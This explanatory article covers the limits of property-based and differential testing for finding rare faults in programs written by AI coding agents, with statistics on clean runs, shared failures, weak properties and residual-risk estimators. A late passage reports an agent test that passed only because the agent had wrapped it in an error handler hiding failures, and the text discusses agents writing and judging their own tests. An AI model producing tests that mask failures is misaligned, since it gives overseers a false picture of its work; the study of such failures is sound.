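# Limits of property-based and differential testing for catching rare failures in AI-generated programs

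## The two testing methods and what makes a failure rare

Property-based testing and differential testing are automatic methods of looking for errors in programs. In a traditional test suite, a person picks each input and works out the correct output. The automatic methods generate thousands or millions of inputs. Property-based testing checks every output against a general rule, while differential testing runs a second program on the same inputs and compares the results. Both methods are more than twenty years old, and people now use them to help judge the work of AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little human help. An agent's program may be right on nearly every input and wrong on a few. Whether the tests find those few depends largely on choices the tester makes before testing starts.

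A test needs an input and a verdict. The generator is the code that produces the inputs, and the oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, be it a rule, a second program or a person. Generating a million inputs is easy, but nobody can work out a million right answers by hand. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and note that without automation a human has to do it.

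### Property-based testing

Property-based testing in its present form goes back to QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property, a rule that the program's output must satisfy for every valid input. For a function that reverses lists, one such rule is that reversing a list twice gives back the original, which can be checked without knowing the reverse of any particular list. QuickCheck generates random lists, runs the function on each one and checks the rule. If an input breaks the rule, QuickCheck prints that input as a counterexample. If 100 tests pass, it reports success and stops. Claessen and Hughes admit that 100 is "rather arbitrary", and the user can change it.

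Many rules hold only under a condition. For example, inserting a number into a list should leave the list sorted, but only if it was already sorted. QuickCheck discards inputs that don't meet the condition and generates new ones, up to a default limit of 1,000 candidates.

Random counterexamples can be large, which makes the cause of a failure hard to see. Andy Gill, an early user, added a step now called shrinking. Once an input fails, the tool tries smaller variants of it to find one that also fails. In some cases this produced much smaller counterexamples and greatly cut the time Gill needed to understand a bug.

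Fuzzing is closely related to property-based testing. Kim (2026), in *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote at a programming languages conference, distinguishes the two by their inputs and oracles. Basic fuzzing feeds a program random input and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Property-based testing uses well-formed inputs and a stronger oracle, which can also catch a program that runs normally but returns a wrong number.

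### Differential testing

McKeeman set out the other method, differential testing, in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after several years of testing C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Differential testing needs at least two programs that should behave alike. The tester uses the output of one, the reference, as the standard for the other.

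McKeeman's generator built C programs from a grammar in which each rule had a probability. Scripts passed every generated program to all the compilers. They kept a test if the compiler under test crashed or ran forever, or if the compiled programs finished with different output, and discarded it if everything agreed.

Shrinking mattered even more here, since a generated program of 500 to 600 lines makes a poor bug report. A script applied 23 kinds of shortening, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and reran the test after each change. It kept the change if the problem was still there and undid it otherwise, stopping when a whole round of attempts had no effect. This usually produced a program of a few lines, but it could take more than 10,000 compilations. The bug report given to a person was a small script that listed the compiler version and settings, showed the output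 and could rerun the test.

That person still had to decide whether each difference was a fault. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two correct compilers can produce different results. Rounding also causes harmless differences, which McKeeman dealt with by printing only a few significant digits. Testers of numerical programs often set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference between two outputs that still counts as agreement.

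With three or more programs, the tester can take a vote on which output is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used this approach for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried silently produced wrong code for some valid input. They rightly call voting a heuristic, because the majority can be wrong, and if all the compilers make the same error, their outputs agree and the error goes undetected.

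The two methods overlap, since agreement between two programs is itself a property. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to compare two of their own logic programs and found three bugs, all caused by unjustified assumptions about the input. Both programs relied on one of those assumptions, that no clause would contain the same symbol twice. If both had failed in the same way, the comparison would not have revealed the bug.

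### Failure regions and failure rates

A program's failure region is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong result. Its failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in that region. If *p(x)* is the probability of drawing input *x*, the failure rate is the sum of *p(x)* over all *x* in the failure region. The rate depends on the distribution as well as the program, so a failure is rare or common only relative to some way of choosing inputs.

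Two distributions matter in practice: the test distribution, which is how likely the generator is to produce each input, and the use distribution, which is how likely each input is when the program is in use. Claessen and Hughes considered it "meaningless to talk about random testing without discussing the distribution of test data". In their view, random tests work best when their inputs are distributed like the actual data, but the author of reusable code cannot know what data later users will have.

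Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The agent writes one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Under the Gregorian rule, as the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives it, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. Of the 99 century years from year 1 to year 9999, 24 are divisible by 400, and the function is wrong on the other 75.

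Now let the tester draw years from 1 to 9999 with equal chance, and let the oracle judge each year correctly. One test finds the fault with probability 75/9999, or 0.75%. The chance that 100 independent tests all miss it is (1 − 0.0075)^100, about 47%. Nearly half of all testers who did this would get a clean run, a series of tests with no observed failure. Other ranges give very different results for the same function:

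| Years drawn with equal chance | Number of years | Years with a wrong result | Failure rate | Chance that 100 tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9999 | 9,999 | 75 | 0.75% | 47% |
| 1800 to 2200 | 401 | 4 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1901 to 2099 | 199 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Century years from 100 to 9900 | 99 | 75 | 76% | practically 0% |

If a test fails, shrinking helps to explain why. A failure on the year 8300 looks arbitrary, but a failure on 100, the smallest failing year, points to the century rule. How close the tool gets to 100 depends on which smaller values it tries. A tool that only tried halving would stop at 8300, because the function is right on 4150.

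Whether the fault does any harm depends on the use distribution. It never causes a failure in a program that schedules loan repayments up to 2060. In an archive of parish registers from 1700 to 1900, it affects three years out of 201, or about 1.5% of entries if they are spread evenly over the years. Copying the function unchanged from the loan program into the archive would therefore raise its failure rate from zero to about 1.5%.

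### Three ways of missing a failure

The clean runs in the table all occur because the generator never draws an input from the failure region, or draws one too rarely. Running more tests helps only in the second case. Testing the leap-year function on every year from 1901 to 2099, for example, would still produce a clean run. Default settings can also keep the generator out of the failure region. The first integer generator that Claessen and Hughes show in their paper picks numbers from −20 to 20, so the leap-year function would pass any number of tests with it.

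Differential testing also misses a failure if the reference has the same error. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* describes such an error in a spreadsheet that a tester might reasonably use as a reference for dates. The error began in Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet, and Microsoft adopted it so that both programs would number the days alike. The agent's function is also wrong on 1900, so it agrees with Excel and differential testing finds nothing. This is a shared failure, an input on which two or more separately written programs are all wrong.

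Excel handles the later century years correctly, so a comparison on 2100 would expose the error in the agent's function. But according to Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year*, versions before Excel 97 covered only the years 1900 to 2078. The faulty function and the spreadsheet give the same result for all 179 of those years, so a tester who compared them on every year the spreadsheet accepts would not find the error.

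Microsoft has left the error in place because a correction would move almost all dates in existing worksheets by a day. The only remaining symptom is a wrong weekday for dates before 1 March 1900, which Microsoft calls rare because most users do not enter such dates. That is probably a fair claim about the distribution of dates users enter, but a historian typing up a diary from January 1900 would get the wrong weekday for every date.

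Finally, the fault may lie in the specification, meaning that a stated requirement or property is wrong, ambiguous or incomplete compared with what the user wanted. For example, the property "four years after a leap year is a leap year" is wrong, because 1896 was a leap year and 1900 was not, but it sounds right and has held for every leap year since 1904. A correct function violates this property, while the faulty function always satisfies it, because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4. The Gregorian rule gives 2,424 leap years between years 1 and 9999, and 75 of them break the property. A test that draws 100 of these leap years at random would reject a correct function about 96% of the time and always pass the faulty one.

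Testing a true property can be far more effective than checking one year at a time. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory, a 400-year cycle has 97 leap years. The agent's function counts 100 in any 400 consecutive years, so a test of this property fails on the first input it draws.

The request for a leap-year function is also ambiguous about which calendar the user wants, and no amount of testing can resolve that. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the century exception in 1582, and under the older Julian calendar every fourth year was a leap year. If the user wants historical dates, the agent's function is right to treat 1100 as a leap year, and the failure region shrinks from 75 years to 63.

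Incomplete properties are easy to write and to overlook. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, gives a sample property-based test for a sorting function, which checks that no element of the result is larger than the next one. A function that returned an empty list for every input would pass this test.

### Why the problem is pressing for agents

Human programmers make all of these mistakes too. Claessen and Hughes found errors in roughly equal numbers in the generators, the specifications and the programs. Agents produce more code, and they often combine roles that used to belong to different people. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a preprint, describes a typical arrangement in which the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and declares the work ready. People cannot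 read code line by line as fast as agents produce it, so they rely on the test results. If the agent has misread the request, its code and tests can agree and both be wrong. Sion and April liken this to earlier experiments in which separately written programs failed together. Kim adds that AI now generates specifications as well, which removes another point where another person might have noticed the error.

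Early measurements suggest the effect is substantial. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, a preprint from the University of Luxembourg, had five language models write solutions to standard programming tasks and kept the wrong ones, so the faults were the models' own mistakes. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Both figures are low partly because the researchers dropped solutions that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. They also used mostly small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents. The gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance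 Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found evidence of the effect, using the share of useful tests, meaning those that fail on the buggy code and pass on the corrected version. When models worked from buggy code, that share averaged only 2.98%.

Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services to see whether tests would detect them. A verifier without access to the builder's conversation or tests detected more of them than the builder's tests did, though it occasionally demanded behaviour that the specification did not require. Switching to a verifier from another company brought no further gain. The original programs were correct, so the builder's tests had not missed any faults in them, but the same tests would still have passed with some of the planted faults in place.

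## Deciding how many tests are needed

The formula behind the leap-year table also gives the number of tests needed. If a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs that the generator draws, *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this probability must be 5%, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* that is close to 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. With years from 1 to 9999, the century fault has a rate of 0.75%, so a tester needs 398 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/*p* tests, and a 99.9% chance takes about 6.9/*p*.

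In practice the tester doesn't know *p*, but can use the same formula to bound it when all *n* tests pass. A program with a failure rate above about 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% is how often the tests would catch a program whose failure rate is at the bound, not the probability that this program's rate is below it. The bound is also not an estimate of the program's failure rate, which may well be zero.

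| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that bound, with a million calls a day | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 99% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 15 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 0.005% |

The first row shows QuickCheck's default, and the third matches the compiler test runs discussed later in the section on repair. The daily figures hold only if the inputs in actual use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten always requires ten times as many tests.

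The rule also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution and an oracle that recognises every failure. If the oracle recognises only half of the failures, a run that reports none bounds the rate of only that half, and the bound on the overall failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. A weak property therefore loosens the bound in the same way as running fewer tests.

### What a clean run implies about future runs

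Users mostly want to know how long a program will keep working. Answering that takes a prior, a probability distribution describing what the tester believed about the failure rate before testing. Suppose the tester starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability density for a rate *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, which concentrates near zero. Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*m* and integrating over *p* gives the chance that *m* further tests also pass:

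(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* = *n*, this probability is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), slightly more than one half. A program that has passed 1,000 tests has about a 50% chance of passing 1,000 more, and one that has passed a million has about the same chance of passing another million.

If a program is called a million times a day, its chance of getting through the first day without a failure is about 0.1% after 1,000 clean tests. The chance rises to 50% after a million clean tests and 95% after about 19 million.

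The uniform prior is pessimistic because it assigns equal probability to a program failing on more than half of its inputs and to it failing on fewer. Few people would believe that of a program written by a capable programmer or agent. People have long disagreed about how much a more favourable prior can help when assessing safety-critical software.

### How low a rate testing can show

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers in parallel would still need 340 years. They also rejected the shortcut of building several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because the multiplication is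 valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot establish independence at such low rates either.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the Bayesian form of the argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A tester without strong prior beliefs who has watched a system run for some time without failure can give only even odds that it will run about as long again without failing. They also examined other kinds of evidence, such as the decline in failures as developers remove faults and the quality of the development process. They concluded that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims, though still far from what the most critical systems require.

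Both papers concerned systems that have to be tested in real time. Many programs that agents write are functions that finish in a fraction of a second, so running far more tests can be feasible. For a function called a million times a day to have a 95% chance of running for ten years without a failure, its failure rate must be below about 1.4 × 10^−11. By the rule of three, showing this takes roughly 210 billion tests with no failures. One processor would finish them in two and a half days at a microsecond per test, but would need more than 65 years at ten milliseconds per test. Even in the fast case, the oracle has to be right about failures that occur once in 70 billion inputs, which is much harder to achieve than finding the computing time.

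The usual reply to the 1993 papers is that testers rarely start from ignorance. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, combined test results with a prior probability that the program has no fault at all. Call this probability *c*, and suppose that the program otherwise fails at some unknown rate *p*. Let *x* = (1 − *p*)^*n* be the chance that the faulty version passes *n* tests. After *n* clean tests, the chance of *n* more is

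(*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*²) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*)

This is smallest when *x* = √*c*/(1 + √*c*), where it equals 2√*c*/(1 + √*c*). So if a tester gives the program even odds of being correct, the chance of *n* further clean tests is at least 83%, however often the faulty version fails. If *c* is 90%, the chance is at least 97%.

Most of this gain disappears when the program will run far more often than it has been tested. With even prior odds, 1,000 clean tests and a million future calls, the guaranteed chance of no failure is only 50.2%. In the worst case, the fault is rare enough that 1,000 tests would probably miss it but common enough that a million calls would probably trigger it. The clean tests are hardly any evidence against such a fault, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

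That makes the source of *c* important. An agent's score on a coding benchmark may be a poor value for *c*, because benchmarks usually count a program as correct if it passes a finite set of tests. The score can therefore include programs with rare faults, which *c* is supposed to exclude.

### How rare real faults are

If most faults affected several percent of inputs, a few hundred tests would be enough and the low rates above would rarely matter. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) relies on most faults being this common. Its method uses language models to generate many programs for the same task, uses a model to generate test inputs, and groups the programs whose outputs agree on every input. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the method returns one program from that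 group. Otherwise, it returns no answer.

A correct and a faulty program can end up in the same group if their outputs match on every test input. When two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, Ravuri and Amarasinghe put the chance of this at (1 − δ)^*m* for *m* tests. They consider hundreds of tests sufficient because they believe most real defects, such as off-by-one errors and faulty edge-case branches, affect "a sizable slice of the input space", though they offer no data for this claim.

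If the claim holds, the method needs few tests. If two programs differ on 5% of inputs, 100 random tests miss the difference 0.6% of the time. If they differ on 1% of inputs, 500 tests miss it 0.7% of the time. But if they differ on only one input in 10,000, 500 tests miss it 95% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 programs agree on all the tests, and 20 of those 60 share such a rare fault. The method then reports 60% confidence but has a one-in-three chance of returning a faulty program.

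Off-by-one errors and edge cases are odd examples for this argument, because they often affect very few inputs. The share of tests that expose a mistake also depends on the generator as much as on the mistake. For example, writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" matters only when the two numbers are equal. If a generator draws both from −20 to 20, they are equal in 2.4% of tests, and 200 tests will almost certainly reveal the mistake. If it draws both evenly from all 32-bit integers, they are equal about once in 4.3 billion tests.

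The paper's experiments, which used the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, leave the question open. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, the strictest threshold produced answers for 33 tasks (15.6%), all of them correct. By the rule of three, no errors in 33 tasks is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Even this bound is too favourable, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the threshold afterwards as one that left no errors. A program also counts as correct if its fault is rare enough to escape both the method's tests and the benchmark's, and the paper lists hidden edge cases among its limitations. The formula also assumes random inputs, but a model that invents inputs may pick edge cases deliberately, which would help, or overlook the same ones as the programs.

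Evidence from older software suggests a mixture of common and rare faults. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million sessions across 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that repeatedly fuzzes open-source projects. The detection rate was high in early sessions because many bugs were already there when fuzzing began. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, kept growing in later sessions, and changes in coverage contributed to finding further bugs. These results are consistent with the first sessions finding the easy faults and leaving harder ones. But the projects changed during the study, so some of the later bugs may have been new.

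Dristi and Dwyer (2026) provide a more direct test with *DIFUZZI*, a differential testing tool. It takes a reference program and a candidate program, and a language model writes the input generator. A fuzzer then tries to reach new code in either program, stopping by default after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The score is the share of inputs on which both programs behave alike, and a score of 1 can serve as a verdict that they are equivalent.

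Dristi and Dwyer ran the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. In half of the pairs, the candidate was the reference with one planted edit. In the rest, it was a separate solution written by a person or by Qwen 2.5 Coder-32B. Of the pairs that the benchmarks' own tests showed to be different, the tool detected all of those with planted edits but only 92% of those with separate solutions. It gave the remaining 8% a perfect score. Either the differences were rare under the tool's test distribution, or its generator could not produce the inputs that reveal them. A tester who had judged the tool only by planted faults would have expected it to detect every difference.

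If the 1,000 inputs were independent draws, the rule of three would bound the rate of disagreement after a perfect score at 0.3%, which allows 3,000 wrong results a day at a million daily calls. But the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs and discards duplicates, so the rule does not strictly apply, and no simple formula converts a perfect score into a failure rate. Choosing inputs this way may well make the tests more thorough, as they covered on average 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones. Dristi and Dwyer caution that agreement on the tested inputs does not prove equivalence.

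### Many programs and many candidates

A threshold that looks strict for one program lets many faulty programs through when an organisation applies it to thousands. Suppose agents produce 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct and 100 each fail on one input in 1,000. A program is accepted if it passes 1,000 tests. A faulty program passes with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, so about 37 of the 937 accepted programs are faulty. The tester can't tell which, because every accepted program passed all its tests.

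A stricter standard requires only moderately more testing. To keep the chance of accepting even one program with a failure rate above *p* at 5%, the threshold for each of *N* programs must be 5%/*N*. This takes about ln(20*N*)/*p* tests per program. For 1,000 programs and a rate of 0.3%, each program needs 3,300 tests instead of 1,000. The number grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so a million programs would need about 5,600 tests each.

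The more versions of a program an agent tries, the less protection tests give against accepting a bad one. An agent may write 20 versions, run them all on the same 1,000 tests and return one that passes. If every version fails on 0.3% of inputs, and no two fail on the same input, each version has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 64%, and with 100 versions it is over 99%. If all the versions fail on the same inputs, they pass or fail together and the chance stays at 5%.

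The share of passing versions that are faulty depends on how often the agent gets the program right. If half of its versions are correct and the rest fail on 0.3% of inputs, fewer than 5% of the versions that pass are faulty. If only one version in 100 is correct, 83% of those that pass are faulty. A user who sees only the final program and its passing test results cannot tell these situations apart. Knowing how many versions the agent discarded would help.

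The remedy is to test the chosen version again on inputs that were not used to choose it. The rule of three then applies to the new tests. In the example with one correct version in 100, another 1,000 tests without a failure would reduce the share of faulty programs among those accepted from 83% to about 20%.

### Estimating the remaining risk from what the tests have seen

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests, although a test run contains much more information. If two programs both pass 1,000 tests, one that was still reaching new code at the end seems riskier than one that had stopped doing so hundreds of tests earlier. Böhme turned this intuition into a method in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing like a wildlife survey. Each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, corresponds to a species, and the tester estimates how likely the next input is to show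 a new behaviour.

The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 1,000 inputs to a program that reads dates take six different paths, four of them 700, 250, 45 and 3 times and the other two once each. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 2/1000, or 0.2%. If we set aside each input in turn and compare its path with those of the other 999, the path is new for exactly two inputs, so new paths turn up at a rate of about two in a thousand.

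Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that, if an undiscovered failure counts as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals a failure cannot exceed the chance that it reveals any new behaviour. An estimate of the latter should therefore be a cautious estimate of the risk of failure.

The Good–Turing estimate can be wrong for the leap-year function. Suppose the function passes tests on 100 years drawn from 1 to 9999. It has returned "leap year" about 25 times and "not a leap year" about 75 times. No behaviour has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, while the true failure rate is 0.75%. The fault is a missing check, so there is no unexecuted code to reveal it, and the function handles a failing input like any other year divisible by 4. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for the same run, which is crude but correct.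 Good–Turing is most useful when failures come from code that the tests have not yet reached.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the probability of unseen outcomes is consistent for every distribution. Without some assumption about how the rare behaviours are distributed, even unlimited data do not guarantee that the estimate's relative error becomes small.

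In Lee and Böhme's experiments, the estimates usually erred on the side of caution. Testers often count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many pieces. In an example from the paper, the 100th test enters a rarely used part of the program for the first time. The number of code pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece. That number rises only from 2 to 3, giving an estimate of 0.03.

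On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's. Someone who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much testing time. When deciding whether to accept a program, it is better for an estimate to be too high than too low, because an overestimate mainly leads to extra testing.

Coverage-guided fuzzers make estimation harder. Such a fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it, so the chance of finding a particular error changes during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting distortion adaptive bias. Suppose one input reaches a rare branch. In purely random testing, that branch might remain a behaviour seen once for a long time. A coverage-guided fuzzer soon reaches it again with similar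 inputs, so it no longer counts as a behaviour seen once. The Good–Turing estimate of the remaining risk then falls, even though the tester has learned nothing about other rare branches. Böhme and colleagues proposed estimators that correct for the bias, and Lee and Böhme report up to ten times less error with theirs than with Good–Turing in this setting.

Researchers have not settled how far to trust related estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to check 12 such estimators on 100 generated programs for which the right answer is known. The plan includes varying the time interval used to group the tests, which should not affect the results. However, a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues, which the paper cites, used these estimators for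 a related purpose and found that the grouping did affect the results.

In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In theory, the bias is small by then. Both publications describe planned methods and contain no results, so the proposed stopping point is not yet reliable enough to use as a guarantee.

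Another approach applies when the difference between two outputs can be measured as a number. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods from records of smaller ones. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to a fuzzer that looks for security leaks in Java programs. The fuzzer runs a program with two different secrets and measures the difference in how much work the program does, since an attacker might infer a secret from the running time. Baez and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest differences found so far and used it to predict the largest difference that further fuzzing would find.

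In one example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 tests was 69 instructions. The method predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 tests, with an interval from 48 to 99, and the fuzzer found a difference of 96. Across nine larger Java programs, the average predictions were too high by 33% to 207%. They were too low on six of 14 smaller benchmarks, by 3% to 19%. A simpler method, which assumed the largest difference so far would remain the largest, predicted too low a value on 11 of the 14.

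A tester could use the same idea to estimate how far a numerical program's output might differ from its reference. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the method is much less suited to right-or-wrong results, because a yes-or-no answer has no size to extrapolate. They also note that it predicts what the current fuzzer is likely to find, which may be less severe than the program's worst behavior.

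All of these estimates share that last restriction. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes Good–Turing estimates for security certificates, but they give only the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no more efficient than the assessor's, finds something the assessor missed. They don't cover a better-equipped attacker or inputs that the generator cannot produce. After a million clean tests of the leap-year function on years from 1901 to 2099, the rule of three gives a bound of three in a million and the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but neither figure covers the year 2100.

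## Writing the properties

The formulas in the previous section bound only the failures the oracle detects. In property-based testing the oracle is a property, and if it accepts a wrong output, it will keep accepting that output however many tests the tester runs.

A property can be too weak and accept wrong outputs, which lets a faulty program pass. It can also be too strict and reject correct outputs, which causes false alarms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, describe both errors with sets. Let *S* be the set of correct input-output pairs and *A* the set of pairs that the property accepts. The property causes no false alarms if *A* contains all of *S*, and it accepts no wrong outputs if *A* contains nothing outside *S*. Two properties together accept only the pairs that satisfy both, so adding a property that every correct pair satisfies can remove only wrong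 pairs from *A*.

### Sorting as a worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. The obvious property is that the output is in order. As the first section noted, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies this property. So does a function that ignores the values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the length of the input, an example from Li and colleagues.

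The sample test in *The Specification Spectrum*, which checks only the order, also appears in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a post on Anthropic's website by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues. Both print it beside two ordinary examples, one of which requires that 1, 3, 2 become 1, 2, 3. The function that always returns an empty list passes the property but fails that example, so replacing the examples with the property would weaken the tests. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) also print an order-only test in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, but they call it partial because a function that drops elements passes it.

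The missing requirement is that the output has the same elements as the input. A function that returns the list unchanged would satisfy this requirement alone. A function that also satisfies the order property on every input sorts correctly, because there is only one way to write a given collection of numbers in ascending order.

A test that a sort returns "the same elements" has to count repeats. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give their testing agent a comparison that ignores repeats as an example of a good property. Every correct sort satisfies it, but even combined with the order property, it would accept a function that deletes duplicates, such as one that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

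The pair of properties is also complete only for plain numbers. If a program sorts invoices by date, the properties allow two invoices with the same date to come out in either order. A user who expects them to stay in their original order needs a third property.

### Kinds of property and their gaps

Few functions have a complete description as short as the one for sorting. Testers usually rely on a few standard kinds of property, and each kind lets some incorrect programs pass.

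| Kind of property | Example | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: a condition on one output | A sorted list is in order | The function always returns an empty list |
| Round trip: one function undoes another | Decompressing a compressed file gives back the original | Both functions return their input unchanged, so nothing gets smaller |
| Idempotence: a second run changes nothing | Removing double spaces from an already cleaned text has no effect | The function returns every text unchanged |
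| Relation between two runs | A year and the year 400 years later are both leap years or both ordinary years | The function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 |
| Comparison with a simple model | The function agrees with a short, slow version on every year | The function and the model both omit the century rule |

The relation in the fourth row is true in the Gregorian calendar, unlike the first section's rule about adding four years. The faulty function also satisfies it, because 400 is a multiple of 4. The function gives the same wrong answer for 1900 and 2300, so comparing the two results doesn't reveal the fault. A relation between two runs can detect a fault only if the fault affects the two runs differently.

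Round-trip properties have a similar weakness. If a program is supposed to save dates with the month first but writes and reads them with the day first, every date survives the round trip. The error appears only when another program opens the file.

A simple model is the most demanding kind of property because it gives an expected output for every input. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent tested cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs at set times. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules from the manual and compared its list of run times with cronie's. According to the manual, one notation for the day of the week means every second day starting from Sunday. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie's list also included midnight at the start of Monday. The comparison found this error because the manual was explicit and the agent read it correctly.

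Naziri and colleagues also had language models classify a sample of 500 properties the agent had written. After weighting, 54% checked a single output against a condition or an expected value computed by the test. Another 21% checked a relation between two runs, 19% compared the output with another implementation, and 3.5% checked a round trip. In an audit sample, a person decided the cases where two models disagreed.

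One way to look for gaps in a property is to try to write an incorrect program that satisfies it. Li and colleagues automated this in a tool called PROBE. One agent writes a property, and a second agent tries to write an incorrect program that satisfies it. If it succeeds, the first agent has to strengthen the property. The process stops when the second agent fails to find such a program or after a set number of rounds.

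On 256 functions from four Python libraries, the tool's properties detected 77% to 78% of planted faults, depending on the language model, while the same models without the tool detected 68% to 72%. The improvement is useful, but the tool's properties still missed more than a fifth of the planted faults. In a manual check, 95% of the tool's properties were correct, compared with 65% for the models alone.

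The code around a property can also make it useless. In one run that Maaz and colleagues describe, a test passed because the agent had put the whole test inside an error handler, which hid any failure. When the agent reviewed the test, it noticed this and removed the handler. The test then failed and revealed a bug.

### What model-written properties find

Early language models were poor at writing properties. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) tested models on 40 Python library functions and found that the best, GPT-4, produced correct tests for 21% of the documented properties. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), which also used older models, found that its extracted properties lacked 9% to 13% of the constraints.

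Newer models write properties that find faults ordinary tests miss. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues introduce X-PBT, a method in which language models write properties for two standard sets of programming tasks. They applied it to programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had already passed the unit tests, which check individual examples. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property. On one of the two task sets, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private set of tests still failed a property.

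A property can itself be wrong, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of programs in which the method found a real fault. A manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. When a test takes its expected output from a faulty reference solution, a program must give the same wrong answer to pass, which may be how some of the programs passed the private tests.

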